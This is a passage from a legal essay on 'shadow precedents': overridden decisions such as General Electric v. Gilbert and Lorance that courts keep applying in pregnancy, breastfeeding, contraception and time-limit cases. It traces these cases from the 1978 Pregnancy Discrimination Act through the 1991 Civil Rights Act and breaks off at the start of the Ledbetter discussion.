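# Shadow precedents: how courts keep applying reasoning that legislatures have overridden

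## How a legislature overrides a court, and what the override leaves standing

In the United States, Congress writes federal statutes, and courts decide what the words mean when people disagree about them. If Congress thinks a court has misread a statute, it can override the decision by passing a new statute that changes the result. The decision still stays in the law reports, and judges sometimes keep using its reasoning in cases that the new text does not mention.

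The law on pregnancy at work is one example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, did not at first mention pregnancy. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an employer could exclude pregnancy from its disability benefits without discriminating by sex. Congress overrode that decision in 1978 with an amendment covering "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". Two decades later Alicia Martinez, a producer at the cable channel MSNBC, sued over her treatment at work while she was pumping breast milk for her son. District Judge Kaplan dismissed her claims in a 1999 *Memorandum Opinion*. Relying on *Gilbert*, Kaplan wrote that Title VII does not cover distinctions within one sex on a ground that is immaterial to the other, and that only Congress could give breast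 pumping protected status.

So the override protected a worker while she was pregnant, but the overridden decision still governed a few months later, when she was breastfeeding. Kaplan's ruling was typical of its time. Kasdan (2001), in *Reclaiming Title VII and the PDA*, found that federal courts had uniformly rejected such claims. But in 2013 a federal appeals court held that lactation is a medical condition related to pregnancy, and a later court relied on that holding in a ruling excerpted in Pospis Law's *Title VII Pregnancy Discrimination Claim Sufficiently Stated Against Tidal et al* (2018).

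The law professor Deborah Widiss coined the term "shadow precedent" in *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers* (2009) for a decision that courts still follow even though a legislature has overridden its central holding. Widiss accepts that judges should follow the old reasoning where Congress clearly wanted it to survive. She objects that they often follow it despite evidence that Congress wanted to reject it, for instance where the committee that wrote the override had described it as "overruling" the decision.

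### Holdings, rationales and the duty to follow them

When a court decides a case about a statute, later judges can use both its holding and its rationale. The holding is what the court decided, which in *Gilbert* was that the benefits plan did not discriminate by sex. The rationale is the reading of the statute that led to that decision. The *Gilbert* majority reasoned that the plan divided workers into pregnant women and everyone else, and that because "everyone else" included many women, the plan did not sort people by sex. A holding applies only to cases much like the first one, but a rationale can apply more widely, in this case to any condition that only women have.

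Lawyers have long disagreed about where a holding ends and the rationale begins. In practice, American appellate courts publish long explanations of their decisions, and later judges treat the text of those explanations as authority along with the outcome.

How much authority a decision has depends on where the later judge sits. Federal district courts, which hold trials, are below the regional courts of appeals, which are below the Supreme Court. A higher court's decision is binding precedent for the courts below it, which means that they must follow it in any case that is similar in the ways that matter, even when they think it wrong. Justice Neil Gorsuch restated this rule in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), a Supreme Court case about cancelled research grants. The trial judge had drawn support from the dissents in an earlier Supreme Court order.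 Gorsuch wrote that lower judges may disagree with the Supreme Court's decisions but "are never free to defy" them. He was writing for himself and one colleague, but the rule was an old one. According to SCOTUSblog, he applied it to reasoning as well as results, holding that the earlier order's reasoning bound the lower courts.

Federal judges hold their posts for life, so nobody can punish them for breaking this rule. They follow it mostly because they regard it as part of the job. They can, however, distinguish a precedent, which means pointing to a difference between the old case and the new one that makes the old one irrelevant.

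The Supreme Court has more freedom because it can overrule its own decisions. It sometimes does, but it is unusually reluctant to overrule those that interpret statutes. It reasons that Congress can correct a misreading by changing the text. In a 1972 case about professional baseball, the justices admitted that their earlier decisions might be illogical but still left the correction to Congress. This policy makes sense only if an override displaces the reading it was meant to correct.

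### Superseding a decision without overruling it

Congress's power to change the result is not in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2014), a guide for legislators, advises them that they can always amend a statute to supersede the Supreme Court's reading of it. Scholars have tended to describe the effect in the same terms as a court's change of mind. In the definition that William Eskridge set out in 1991, an override is a statute by which Congress deliberately does one of the following:

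- overrules the holding of a decision completely, as a later Court would overrule a precedent it found unsatisfactory;
- changes the result in some material way, so that the same case would now come out differently;
- changes the consequences, so that the same case would come out the same but later ones would not.

Eskridge and Christiansen (2014) used this definition in a larger study, *Congressional Overrides, 1967–2011*. Widiss uses it too, but she objects that it compares a statute to a later Court, when the two do different things.

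When the Supreme Court overrules a decision, it replaces its earlier reading of the law with a new one, and lower courts have only the new one to follow. Congress can only enact new text. It cannot withdraw a court's reading, because the Constitution leaves the interpretation of statutes in particular cases to the courts. The Supreme Court explained in *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994) that its reading of a statute is an authoritative statement of what the statute meant before the decision as well as after it. On this view, *Gilbert* stated what the 1964 law had meant all along, and the 1978 amendment changed the text from 1978 onward. No court had withdrawn the reading in *Gilbert*, and officially the decision stood until a court considered how the new text affected it.

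An override usually adds only a few words to a statute. Passing any statute is hard. Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in each session of Congress, and fewer than a tenth become law. An override faces an extra obstacle, since the side that won in court will usually lobby to keep its victory. Eskridge counted about a dozen overrides of Supreme Court decisions in each Congress between 1975 and 1990, and about twice as many of lower-court decisions. The overrides that pass tend to be worded closely around the decision that provoked them. If the same facts come up again under the same statute, the new text easily settles the case. Courts have more difficulty with similar facts that the drafters did not mention.

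### Three meanings of an override

For those facts everything depends on what Congress did to the rationale, and Widiss separates three possibilities.

Congress may have accepted the court's general reading but made an exception for one application it disliked. A judge who reads the 1978 amendment this way will rule against Martinez, because unfavorable treatment of a condition unique to women would still not be sex discrimination unless the condition is pregnancy, childbirth or something medically related to them.

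Or Congress may have rejected the court's rationale, and passed the override to correct what it saw as a misreading of "because of sex" as well as the outcome. On this view, those words remain in the statute but now have a different meaning, perhaps the one the dissenting justices had urged. If singling out pregnancy is sex discrimination because only women become pregnant, then singling out breastfeeding is too, and Martinez has a case.

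The remaining possibility is that Congress cancelled both the holding and the rationale, as if the court had never made the decision. Unlike a rejection, a cancellation does not give the next judge a contrary reading to apply, so the judge goes back to the statute's original words and to how other courts had read them before the cancelled decision. The judge may be able to settle the new case quickly if those courts agreed, but otherwise has to work the question out afresh.

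This leaves open what happens to the older decisions on which the overridden one relied. Congress may have rejected only the latest decision and left the earlier ones in place, or it may have meant to discredit them all.

The Supreme Court has never said which of these understandings is correct in general, or how judges should choose among them. Widiss found that courts choose inconsistently and often treat the override as an exception. This is the reading that produces shadow precedents, because it keeps the overridden decision's rationale in force everywhere outside the exception.

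### New facts and related statutes

A shadow precedent can arise under the same statute that Congress amended. In breastfeeding cases under Title VII, for example, the facts are new, but the court gives the statute's unamended words the meaning they had in the overridden decision.

An overridden interpretation can also survive under a different statute. Congress often copies wording from one law into another, and courts usually interpret the copies alike. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 largely tracks Title VII, as do the employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which add a duty to make reasonable accommodations. When the Supreme Court interprets a phrase in Title VII, lower courts therefore apply the interpretation to age and disability claims too. If Congress then overrides the interpretation by amending Title VII alone, lower courts must decide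 whether the amendment also changes how they read the other statutes. After Congress changed the standard for proving an employer's motive in 1991, for example, courts almost always kept the overridden standard for age claims, so an interpretation that no longer governed Title VII still governed a statute that had not been before the Court.

Whether this is defensible depends partly on why courts read related statutes alike. The usual justification, that a Congress which borrows words also borrows their settled meaning, cannot fully explain the practice, because the Supreme Court has applied a 1971 reading of Title VII to the age statute, which was written in 1967. A better explanation is that judges want similar laws to develop together. That aim counts against the shadow precedent, because once Congress has changed Title VII, a court that keeps the old reading for age claims makes the two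 statutes diverge.

### The position of the lower judge

A trial judge deciding a breastfeeding claim in the 1990s would start with the amended text and consider whether breastfeeding falls under "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". If she concluded, as many judges did then, that it does not, she would turn to the general ban on discrimination because of sex. The Supreme Court had already interpreted those words, and she would have to decide whether Congress had displaced that interpretation, because the amendment does not expressly say so.

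She must apply the law as Congress enacts it, and Congress has shown that it disliked *Gilbert*. But she must also follow the Supreme Court's precedents unless something has clearly superseded them, and outside pregnancy it is hard to be sure that anything has. If she treats the override as an exception, she can follow Congress on pregnancy and the Court on everything else without openly disobeying either. A habit of interpretation also encourages this reading. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts commonly expect a strong signal from Congress before they conclude that it meant to override existing law.

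Her opinion relies on an old maxim, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, the inference that when a law names one thing, the legislature meant to leave out the things it does not name. A notice that admits guide dogs implies that other dogs should stay outside. Congress, the argument runs, named pregnancy and childbirth and could have named breastfeeding, so it must have been content to leave the Court's treatment of breastfeeding in place. The same inference applies across statutes. Congress amended Title VII but not the age statute, so it must have wanted the old reading to continue there.

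Widiss thinks the maxim that naming one thing excludes others fits a brand-new statute much better than it fits an override. When drafters write a new law, what they leave off a list is some evidence of where they meant the law to stop. The drafters of an override are responding to a decision. They write about the facts of that case because those facts angered them, and they may never have considered others. Also, if discrimination "because of sex" had always included pregnancy, as Congress evidently believed in 1978, then naming pregnancy added nothing to the statute's proper meaning and was necessary only because the Court had said otherwise. Naming it is therefore poor evidence that every unnamed condition falls outside the general words.

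*Expressio unius* also makes an override stronger evidence than silence that Congress approved of the rest of a decision's reasoning. This is odd, because overriding a decision shows more hostility to it than doing nothing. Many judges and scholars hesitate to treat even silence as approval, since members may not have noticed the decision or may have had more urgent business. Canons such as this one are rules of thumb, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, and give way when the context suggests a different reading. Widiss in effect argues that an override is such a context.

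Our judge has a more personal reason for caution. If she declines to follow *Gilbert* and the court of appeals disagrees, it will reverse her, perhaps within a year or two. If she follows *Gilbert* too far, Congress might correct her, but it overrides only a few dozen decisions at a time out of the many thousands that federal courts issue. Widiss infers from this hierarchy that lower court judges worry far more about reversal than about a new statute. Widiss has no survey of judges to support the inference, but the difference in odds is large enough to make it convincing.

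Other explanations are less sympathetic. A judge who simply prefers the old outcome can narrow the override and present the result as obedience to precedent. Widiss left that possibility open in 2009. In a later article for judges, *Communication Breakdown* (2020), she put more weight on ignorance. Lawyers fail to mention the override, research services are slow to flag it, and the court applies the old decision without realizing that Congress has intervened.

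### When the old decision is still good law

Citing an overridden decision is often correct, because courts tend to settle several questions in one case and Congress may object to only one of the answers. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court decided what an employee must prove when an employer acted from both lawful and unlawful motives, and Congress overrode that answer in 1991. The Court also held that an employer who acts on stereotypes about the sexes can be liable for sex discrimination, and the 1991 Act left that holding in place. The same citation can therefore point to valid precedent, when a judge cites the case on stereotyping, or to a shadow precedent, when a judge applies its overridden standard of proof to an age claim.

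Overrides normally apply only to events after they take effect, so a court deciding a dispute about earlier events should use the overridden reading, even years after Congress acted. Congress can also deliberately keep a court's general rule by writing it into the statute next to the exception it wants, in which case judges who later apply the rule are following the statute itself.

Martinez's case fits none of these descriptions. She was pumping milk at MSNBC in 1997, nineteen years after the amendment. Congress had not written *Gilbert*'s rule into Title VII. The reasoning Kaplan took from *Gilbert* supported the one holding that Congress had passed the amendment to undo.

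## Pregnancy, breastfeeding and contraception after General Electric v. Gilbert

General Electric's disability plan paid employees who fell ill or had an accident outside work 60 percent of their normal weekly earnings for up to 26 weeks. It paid nothing for disabilities arising from pregnancy. The women who sued were hourly production workers at the company's plant in Salem, Virginia, and had been pregnant in 1971 or 1972. One of them, Emma Furch, delivered a stillborn baby in April 1972 and was readmitted to hospital days later with a blood clot in her lung. The clot had nothing to do with the pregnancy, but the company refused that claim too, because under its rules her coverage had ended when she went on pregnancy leave.

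The trial court and the appeals court ruled for the women, and the five other federal appeals courts that had considered the question agreed. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the company.

### How the justices compared men and women

The *Gilbert* majority based its reasoning on *Geduldig v. Aiello*, a constitutional case the Court had decided two years earlier. California's disability insurance program for workers, like General Electric's, excluded pregnancy, and the challengers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. The Court upheld the program and explained in a footnote why it did not regard the exclusion as sex discrimination. The majority in *Gilbert* took from that footnote the division between "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons", which does not separate the sexes because the second group includes women. Under *Geduldig*, a state could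 draw such a line on any reasonable basis, unless it was using pregnancy as a pretext for discriminating against women.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority in *Gilbert*, applied this footnote to Title VII. Congress had not defined "discrimination" in the 1964 law, so he started from the word's meaning in the constitutional cases. Under that meaning, excluding pregnancy was not sex discrimination at all.

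Rehnquist also considered whether the plan had the effect of favoring men, which can violate Title VII even if the employer meant no harm. He found that it did not, because the plan covered the same conditions for men and women and nobody had shown that the package was worth more to men. In 1970 General Electric paid out an average of $82.57 for each insured woman and $45.76 for each man, without covering pregnancy. Rehnquist treated pregnancy as an additional risk that only women face. He reasoned that an employer with no disability plan would break no law, even though pregnant workers would feel the lack of one most, and he did not see how an employer could break the law by offering a plan that covered everything except pregnancy.

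Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that the company insured men against disabilities from prostate operations, vasectomies and circumcisions, which women do not have. It also covered disabilities that employees had brought on themselves, such as those from sports injuries or cosmetic surgery, so it could hardly have excluded pregnancy for being voluntary. Pregnancy was the only disability it excluded. Brennan pointed out that under the U.S. Supreme Court majority's reasoning, a company could list every human ailment, strike out all those that mainly affect women, and still claim to treat the sexes equally, because men could not claim for the missing ailments either.

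Justice John Paul Stevens argued in a separate dissent that, because insurance deals with future risks, the plan divided workers into those who faced a risk of pregnancy and those who did not, rather than into pregnant and nonpregnant workers. That is very nearly a division between women and men. He also thought *Geduldig* was a poor guide to a 1964 statute, since Congress could not have relied on language the Court used ten years later.

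In effect, the majority would find sex discrimination in a rule like this one only if everyone it favored was a man, while the dissenters thought it enough that everyone it disfavored was a woman. Nearly all the later disputes over breastfeeding and contraception depend on which comparison a judge makes.

### The 1978 Act and Newport News

Congress overrode *Gilbert* with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which has two main clauses. The first adds a definition to Title VII under which "because of sex" and "on the basis of sex" "include, but are not limited to," pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions. The second requires employers to treat women affected by those conditions the same as other people "similar in their ability or inability to work".

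Members of Congress clearly disagreed with the Court's rationale. The House committee wrote that "the dissenting Justices correctly interpreted the Act", and the Senate committee quoted both dissents with approval. Representative Augustus Hawkins told the House that the bill did not really add anything to Title VII as he and most of his colleagues had understood it.

Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far the override reached in *Newport News Shipbuilding v. EEOC* (1983), a case between a shipbuilder and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. After the Act passed, the shipbuilder gave its female employees full hospital coverage for childbirth but kept a $500 limit on hospital charges for an ordinary delivery by a male employee's wife. A male employee complained that this discriminated against men. A woman who worked at the shipyard could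 get full hospital coverage for her husband, but a man's coverage for his wife was limited for childbirth.

Stevens now wrote for a majority of seven. He held that Congress had rejected both the result in *Gilbert* and the test of discrimination the Court had used there. He acknowledged that the debates had been about women at work, not the wives of male workers, but he refused to infer that Congress had meant to limit the Act to the problem that prompted it. He decided the case largely on the original words of Title VII. In a footnote he explained that he relied on the 1978 Act only insofar as it had "unequivocally rejected" *Gilbert*, and that the rest followed from general principles of Title VII law. The Court thus treated the override as evidence about the meaning of words Congress had left unamended, and applied that meaning to people the drafters had barely discussed. Widiss thinks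 courts should do this more often.

Rehnquist dissented from the seven-to-two decision. He read the Act as protecting only pregnant employees, and the wives in this case were not employees. He wrote that Congress had shown that it disliked the result in *Gilbert*, but "it is the Court, and not Congress, which is now overruling *Gilbert*". Although the majority rejected this narrow reading of the override, several lower courts later reasoned much as he had.

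### Wallace and Martinez

Martha Wallace, an accounting clerk at Pyro Mining, had a baby in February 1987. Four days before she was due back at work, she asked for another six weeks' leave because the baby refused a bottle and would only breastfeed. The company refused and dismissed her when she did not return. In *Wallace v. Pyro Mining Co*, Simpson (1990) rejected her sex discrimination claim.

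Simpson, a federal trial judge in Kentucky, began with *Gilbert* and found no significant difference between that case and Wallace's. He saw no sex discrimination in the refusal, because the company "merely removes one situation, breast-feeding" from its list of accepted reasons for time off. His wording closely follows the *Geduldig* footnote, where California "merely removes one physical condition". Any claim Wallace had therefore depended on a later change in the law. The only one he could find was the 1978 Act, which he held did not help her. He concluded that Congress used "related medical conditions" to mean incapacitating conditions that normally call for medical care, and that breastfeeding is not one.

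Simpson thus treated the override as an exception, with *Gilbert* governing whatever falls outside the words that Congress added. That reading is correct only if *Gilbert*'s rationale is still the law beyond pregnancy, but the Supreme Court had held seven years earlier, in *Newport News*, that Congress had rejected that rationale. Simpson did not mention the case. He described the 1978 Act as filling a gap that *Gilbert* had created, and he omitted the words "but are not limited to" when he set out the Act's new definition.

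Wallace might have lost even without *Gilbert*. She was asking for time off that the company did not offer to men, and the House committee had written in 1978 that an employer need not pay benefits to a woman who wants to stay home to take care of her child. Simpson cited that passage and could have rested his decision on it alone. The appeals court affirmed the result without an opinion, so, as Widiss notes, it neither approved nor disapproved of his use of *Gilbert*.

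Alicia Martinez's claim against MSNBC was harder to dispose of in this way, because she complained of offensive remarks and a demotion as well as the facilities for pumping milk. In *Martinez v. N.B.C. Inc* (1999), Judge Kaplan cited *Wallace* as an example of a court applying *Gilbert*. He never mentioned that Congress had overridden *Gilbert*, and he referred to the 1978 Act only in a footnote summarizing other breastfeeding cases. He cited *Newport News* only as an example of an employer that had given men and women different benefits.

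Martinez's lawyers bear some responsibility for this, since they did not dispute Kaplan's account of *Gilbert*. They argued that she had suffered "sex-plus" discrimination, in which an employer mistreats women who have another characteristic, such as being married. Kaplan replied that this theory requires a comparison with men who have the same characteristic, and no man pumps breast milk. This extends the comparison in *Gilbert* slightly. If a woman must always find a man in the same position, an employer can single out anything that only women's bodies do. Her harassment claim failed for the same reason. So did her claim that MSNBC had retaliated against her for complaining, because Title VII protects only people who complain about something it forbids.

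Other judges read the 1978 Act just as narrowly. Jonathan Turley's *Federal Court Rejects “Lactation Discrimination” Claim* (2012) quotes a court's reasoning that if Congress had wanted the Act to cover such child-care concerns, "it would have said so in plain language". In 2000 a federal court in Ohio relied on *Gilbert* to reject a breastfeeding claim against Wal-Mart. Kasdan argued in 2001 that the courts were reviving an analysis Congress had already rejected.

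### Erickson and Union Pacific

Contraception divided the courts from the start. The first federal decision was *Erickson v. Bartell Drug Co.* (2001), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Jennifer Erickson, a pharmacist, sued her employer because its health plan did not pay for prescription contraceptives, although it paid for other preventive drugs, including those that lower blood pressure and cholesterol. Judge Robert Lasnik ruled for her, writing that the exclusion left a "gaping hole" in the coverage offered to women, according to ABC News's *Court Orders Birth-Control Coverage* (2001).

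Lasnik accepted that Congress had no specific intention about contraceptives in 1978, since it had chosen its words to address the facts of *Gilbert*. But in his view, Congress had embraced the dissenters' broader understanding of sex discrimination when it overrode the decision. An employer therefore could not justify excluding a benefit designed only for women by pointing out that it offered everyone the same list of benefits. Widiss cites the ruling as an example of how an override can change the meaning of words already in the statute.

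Two of the three judges on a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit took the opposite view in *In re Union Pacific Railroad Employment Practices Litigation* (2007). The railroad's health plans paid for routine physical exams, tetanus shots and medication for male-pattern baldness. They did not pay for any contraception for men or women, unless an employee needed it for a medical reason other than preventing pregnancy. The trial court had ruled for the women who sued.

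Judge Raymond Gruender, for the majority, first asked whether contraception was "related" to pregnancy within the meaning of the 1978 Act. The same court had held in 1996 that infertility was not, because pregnancy, childbirth and the conditions related to them occur only after conception. Gruender held that contraception also fell outside the Act because it comes before conception. He found no mention of contraception in the Act or the committee reports, and cited Lasnik's finding that Congress had no specific intention on the subject. He looked no further into what Congress intended, although Lasnik had treated that finding as a reason to ask what Congress believed about sex discrimination in general.

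Gruender read "include, but are not limited to" as a reminder that Title VII also forbids sex discrimination that isn't based on pregnancy. This is a fair reading, but it means that the general ban still applies to whatever the Act leaves out, and the court had to choose a test for applying it. Gruender compared the plans' coverage of contraception for women with their coverage for men, and found no discrimination because the plans covered it for neither. Rehnquist had made much the same comparison. A court that looks only at what a plan excludes will always find that men and women get the same amount of it.

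The majority also gave little weight to an EEOC decision requiring employers who cover other preventive drugs to cover contraceptives, partly because the agency had taken 22 years to issue any guidance on the question. In *Gilbert*, Rehnquist had likewise treated delay as a reason to discount the agency's pregnancy guideline, which came eight years after Title VII was enacted.

Judge Kermit Bye dissented. He would have compared coverage of preventive care as a whole, under which the railroad paid for a drug that men take to prevent an enlarged prostate but not for the drugs that women take to prevent pregnancy. He relied on the *Gilbert* dissents because Congress had adopted their reasoning. He also thought that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit could not confine the Act to women who were already pregnant, because the Supreme Court had held in 1991 that a battery manufacturer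 could not bar women who might become pregnant from jobs that exposed them to lead. He added that even the refusal to pay for vasectomies mattered medically only to women, since only women bear the health consequences of an unplanned pregnancy.

*Union Pacific* is a weaker example of a shadow precedent than *Martinez*, because Gruender did not cite *Gilbert* as authority for his comparison and the two exclusions differ. Union Pacific's exclusion also affected men, who had to pay for their own vasectomies, whereas no man could have claimed pregnancy benefits from General Electric for himself. Widiss still counts the case because the majority treated it as irrelevant that prescription contraceptives were available only for women and that only women become pregnant. *Employment Law* (2008), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the more general point that men and women have different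 health care needs, so identical treatment may not always be equal treatment.

The question soon lost its practical importance for most employees, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most health plans to cover contraceptives regardless of Title VII.

### Breastfeeding since 2013

Many courts have since changed their minds about breastfeeding. The turning point was *EEOC v. Houston Funding* (2013), in which a woman said her employer had fired her for wanting to pump milk at work. The Fifth Circuit held that lactation is a medical condition related to pregnancy, and that firing a woman for lactating is also ordinary sex discrimination because it imposes a burden on women that men could not suffer.

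The first of these holdings brings lactation within the words that Congress added, and the second contradicts the comparison in *Gilbert*. A New York judge quoted the first in the case against the company Tidal that Pospis Law excerpts. Tidal had argued that an employee's need to express milk did not make her a member of a protected class. The judge disagreed, citing a string of decisions that began in 2014 with one from the Southern District of New York, where Kaplan sat when he decided *Martinez*. Stephanie Hicks, a narcotics investigator with the Tuscaloosa police whose case is the subject of the ACLU's *This Officer Was Given an Impossible Choice*, also won, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld her victory in 2017.

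This approach protects nursing mothers by enlarging the exception to *Gilbert*. A judge who counts lactation among "related medical conditions" does not have to decide whether *Gilbert*'s reasoning still applies to anything outside that phrase. Courts were still divided over lactation in 2020, according to the New York Law Journal, and *Communication Breakdown* describes a similar split over contraception. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* on pregnancy lists both subjects as covered by the 1978 Act, but courts do not have to accept the agency's view, as *Union Pacific* shows.

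A woman who is protected from dismissal may still have nowhere to pump breast milk at work. *Medical Condition or Childcare Choice* explains that the Supreme Court's decision in *Young v. UPS* (2015) left employers free to refuse accommodations to pregnant workers unless they grant similar ones to others. *Young* concerned the second clause of the 1978 Act, about equal treatment of people with a similar ability to work, but the Court repeated that the first clause reflects Congress's disapproval of *Gilbert*'s reasoning.

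Congress addressed accommodation in two statutes that became law together in December 2022. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for limitations related to "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions", whether or not they accommodate anyone else. Courts had been arguing over that phrase since *Wallace*. The PUMP for Nursing Mothers Act avoids the dispute by referring specifically to expressing milk. It extended to millions more workers the right to break time and a private place, other than a bathroom, to do so during the first year after a birth. Neither statute changed the words "because of sex" in Title VII.

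Employers can therefore still make the old argument against Title VII claims, and one did so in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, which had decided *Wallace*. Ashley Hamilton lost her job on December 1, 2022, after a dispute about pumping milk and four weeks before the new federal statutes became law. In *Hamilton v. Tompkinsville Drugs*, her employer argued that breastfeeding is not a medical condition related to pregnancy. In February 2024 the judge let her Title VII claim proceed, but only because she also alleged that the company had cut her hours, demoted her and replaced her after her maternity leave. He did not decide whether breastfeeding is a related medical condition. Her claim about the lack of a suitable room survived under a 2019 Kentucky statute that expressly mentions private space for expressing milk.

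### Geduldig's return

*Geduldig* itself has remained good law because it interprets the Constitution, and Congress cannot override that interpretation by statute. In 1978, Congress could only reject the use of *Geduldig*'s comparison under Title VII. A judge who applies *Geduldig* to an equal protection claim is therefore following a binding precedent, not a shadow precedent.

The Supreme Court has recently relied on *Geduldig* in two prominent cases. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the majority cited it to show that a state does not classify people by sex when it regulates a medical procedure that only one sex can undergo. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court upheld a Tennessee law that forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones as treatment for gender dysphoria. The challengers argued,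 among other things, that the law discriminated against transgender people. In response, Chief Justice John Roberts followed *Geduldig* in dividing the people affected into two groups. Only transgender minors sought the drugs for the forbidden purpose, but the minors who could still have them for other conditions included both transgender and non-transgender minors.

Courts now use the footnote in *Geduldig* to support more than it did in 1974. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Newport News*, Stevens pointed out that the main text of *Geduldig* was mostly about whether cost gave California reasonable grounds for excluding pregnancy from coverage.

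*Dobbs* and *Skrmetti* were constitutional cases, and neither restored *Gilbert* as a reading of Title VII. But the Eleventh Circuit applied *Skrmetti*'s reasoning to Title VII in *Lange v. Houston County*. Anna Lange, a transgender woman and sheriff's deputy in Georgia, sued because her employer's health plan did not cover sex-change surgery. A panel ruled for her in 2024, by two votes to one, but the full court ruled for the county in September 2025. The plan did not pay for the surgery for anyone, male or female, and the majority concluded that it did not discriminate by sex or transgender status.

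A version of the *Geduldig* comparison has thus entered Title VII again, borrowed, as in 1976, from a constitutional case about a similar exclusion. It is debatable whether this amounts to following a shadow precedent. Both men and women seek the surgery, so on sex alone *Lange* is closer to *Union Pacific* than to *Gilbert*, and Congress did not address exclusions that affect both sexes in 1978. The court's conclusion about transgender status is harder to separate from *Gilbert*. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being transgender violates Title VII's ban on sex discrimination. If only transgender employees want an excluded treatment, the exclusion looks neutral only when the judge compares them with a group that includes everyone else, which is the comparison Congress rejected for pregnancy.

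## Two overrides in one 1991 Act, read in opposite ways

Congress overrode one decision in 1978 and twelve in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, all twelve about employment discrimination or related lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court later ruled on the reach of two of the 1991 overrides, on May 29, 2007, and May 27, 2008. In the first ruling, it confined the override to the situation Congress had named and kept using the old decision's reasoning. In the second, it treated the old decision as having no remaining force and allowed claims that the new text does not mention. Both overrides are in the same statute, with one statement of purpose, so any general account of what an override does should fit both.

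### The 1990 veto and the word "expanding"

The Court moved to the right when Anthony Kennedy replaced Lewis Powell in 1988, and the next year it ruled against employees in a series of discrimination cases. Senator James Jeffords, then a Republican, called the rulings a "wholesale retreat" from civil rights. Congress passed a bill to override them in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress narrowly failed to overcome the veto. In 1991 House Democrats passed a bill that in some respects went further. The Senate instead negotiated from a Republican bill, and Bush signed the result.

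The compromise changed how Congress described the overrides. The 1990 bill used the language of "restoring" protections that the Court had cut back, and it would have made the overrides retroactive, generally to the day before each decision. The 1991 Act has no such general provision, and its purposes clause refers to "expanding the scope of relevant civil rights statutes", wording that Widiss traces to the Republican counterproposal. "Restoring" a protection implies that the Court misread the law, while "expanding" one may concede that the Court read the old law correctly. But Congress adopted the new wording as part of a fight over whether to reopen old cases, and the wording covers twelve different overrides, so it is weak evidence of what members thought about the reasoning in any one of them.

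The rest of the record also needs careful reading. The House Democrats' bill had a detailed committee report, but some of the bill's provisions never became law. The Senate bill had no report, so its Republican sponsors put a memorandum explaining it into the Congressional Record. The record also includes several reports on the 1990 bill.

### Lorance and the seniority override

An employee who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC, within 180 days of the unlawful practice in some states and 300 in others. *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies* (1989) concerned when that period begins. Until 1979, workers at an AT&T plant earned seniority for all their years there. A new union agreement then gave testers, who were well paid and traditionally men, seniority only for their time as testers. Several years later, women testers lost their jobs in layoffs because they ranked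 low under the new rule. They alleged that the rule was meant to protect the men.

The Court held that the women had complained too late. The rule treated men and women alike on its face, and nobody said that AT&T had applied it unevenly. The only possible wrong was therefore the decision to adopt it, so the time limit for complaining ran from the day the agreement was signed. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that any harm to the women was entirely speculative on that day.

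The majority relied on two older cases. In *United Air Lines v. Evans* (1977), an airline had made a flight attendant resign because she married, then rehired her years later without credit for her earlier service. The Court held that she could not use the lost seniority to revive a complaint about the resignation. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), the Court held that the filing period began when a college denied a professor tenure, not when his final contract ran out a year later.

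Congress overrode *Lorance* with a sentence about seniority systems. When such a system is adopted for a discriminatory purpose, an unlawful practice occurs at its adoption, when a person becomes subject to it, and when it injures someone. This applies "whether or not that discriminatory purpose is apparent on the face" of the rule.

Lower courts had already begun to use *Lorance* in cases about promotions and age discrimination. In response, the Senate sponsors wrote that courts should read the new law as "disapproving the extension of [Lorance] to contexts outside of seniority systems". The House bill would have gone further by changing the general rule, so that the time limit for challenging any discriminatory practice could start when the practice was applied to someone's disadvantage. Congress left that clause out, and a judge could infer that it wanted *Lorance* to survive outside seniority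 systems. Widiss thinks that inference is mistaken, because the clause might have greatly widened liability for all kinds of decisions, which was reason enough to drop it, and because the sponsors of the bill that passed had rejected the wider use of *Lorance*.

Courts kept citing *Lorance* after the 1991 Act overrode it. The Seventh Circuit applied the decision to a disability claim in 1997 and an age claim in 2001. A federal trial judge in New York quoted it in 1998 as authority on time limits without mentioning that Congress had amended the statute.

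### Ledbetter's paychecks

Lilly Ledbetter worked at Goodyear's tire plant in Gadsden, Alabama, from 1979 to 1998, mostly as an area manager. By the end of 1997 she was the only woman in that job and earned $3,727 a month. The lowest-paid of the 15 men earned $4,286 and the highest-paid $5,236. A jury found that Goodyear had paid her less because of her sex, but the appeals court reversed. She had first gone to the EEOC in March 1998, so the 180-day filing period reached back only to September 26, 1997, and the court found too little evidence of bias in the two pay decisions after that date. The Congressional Research Service (2009) explains that the Supreme Court took the case because appeals courts disagreed about how the time limit applies to pay discrimination claims.

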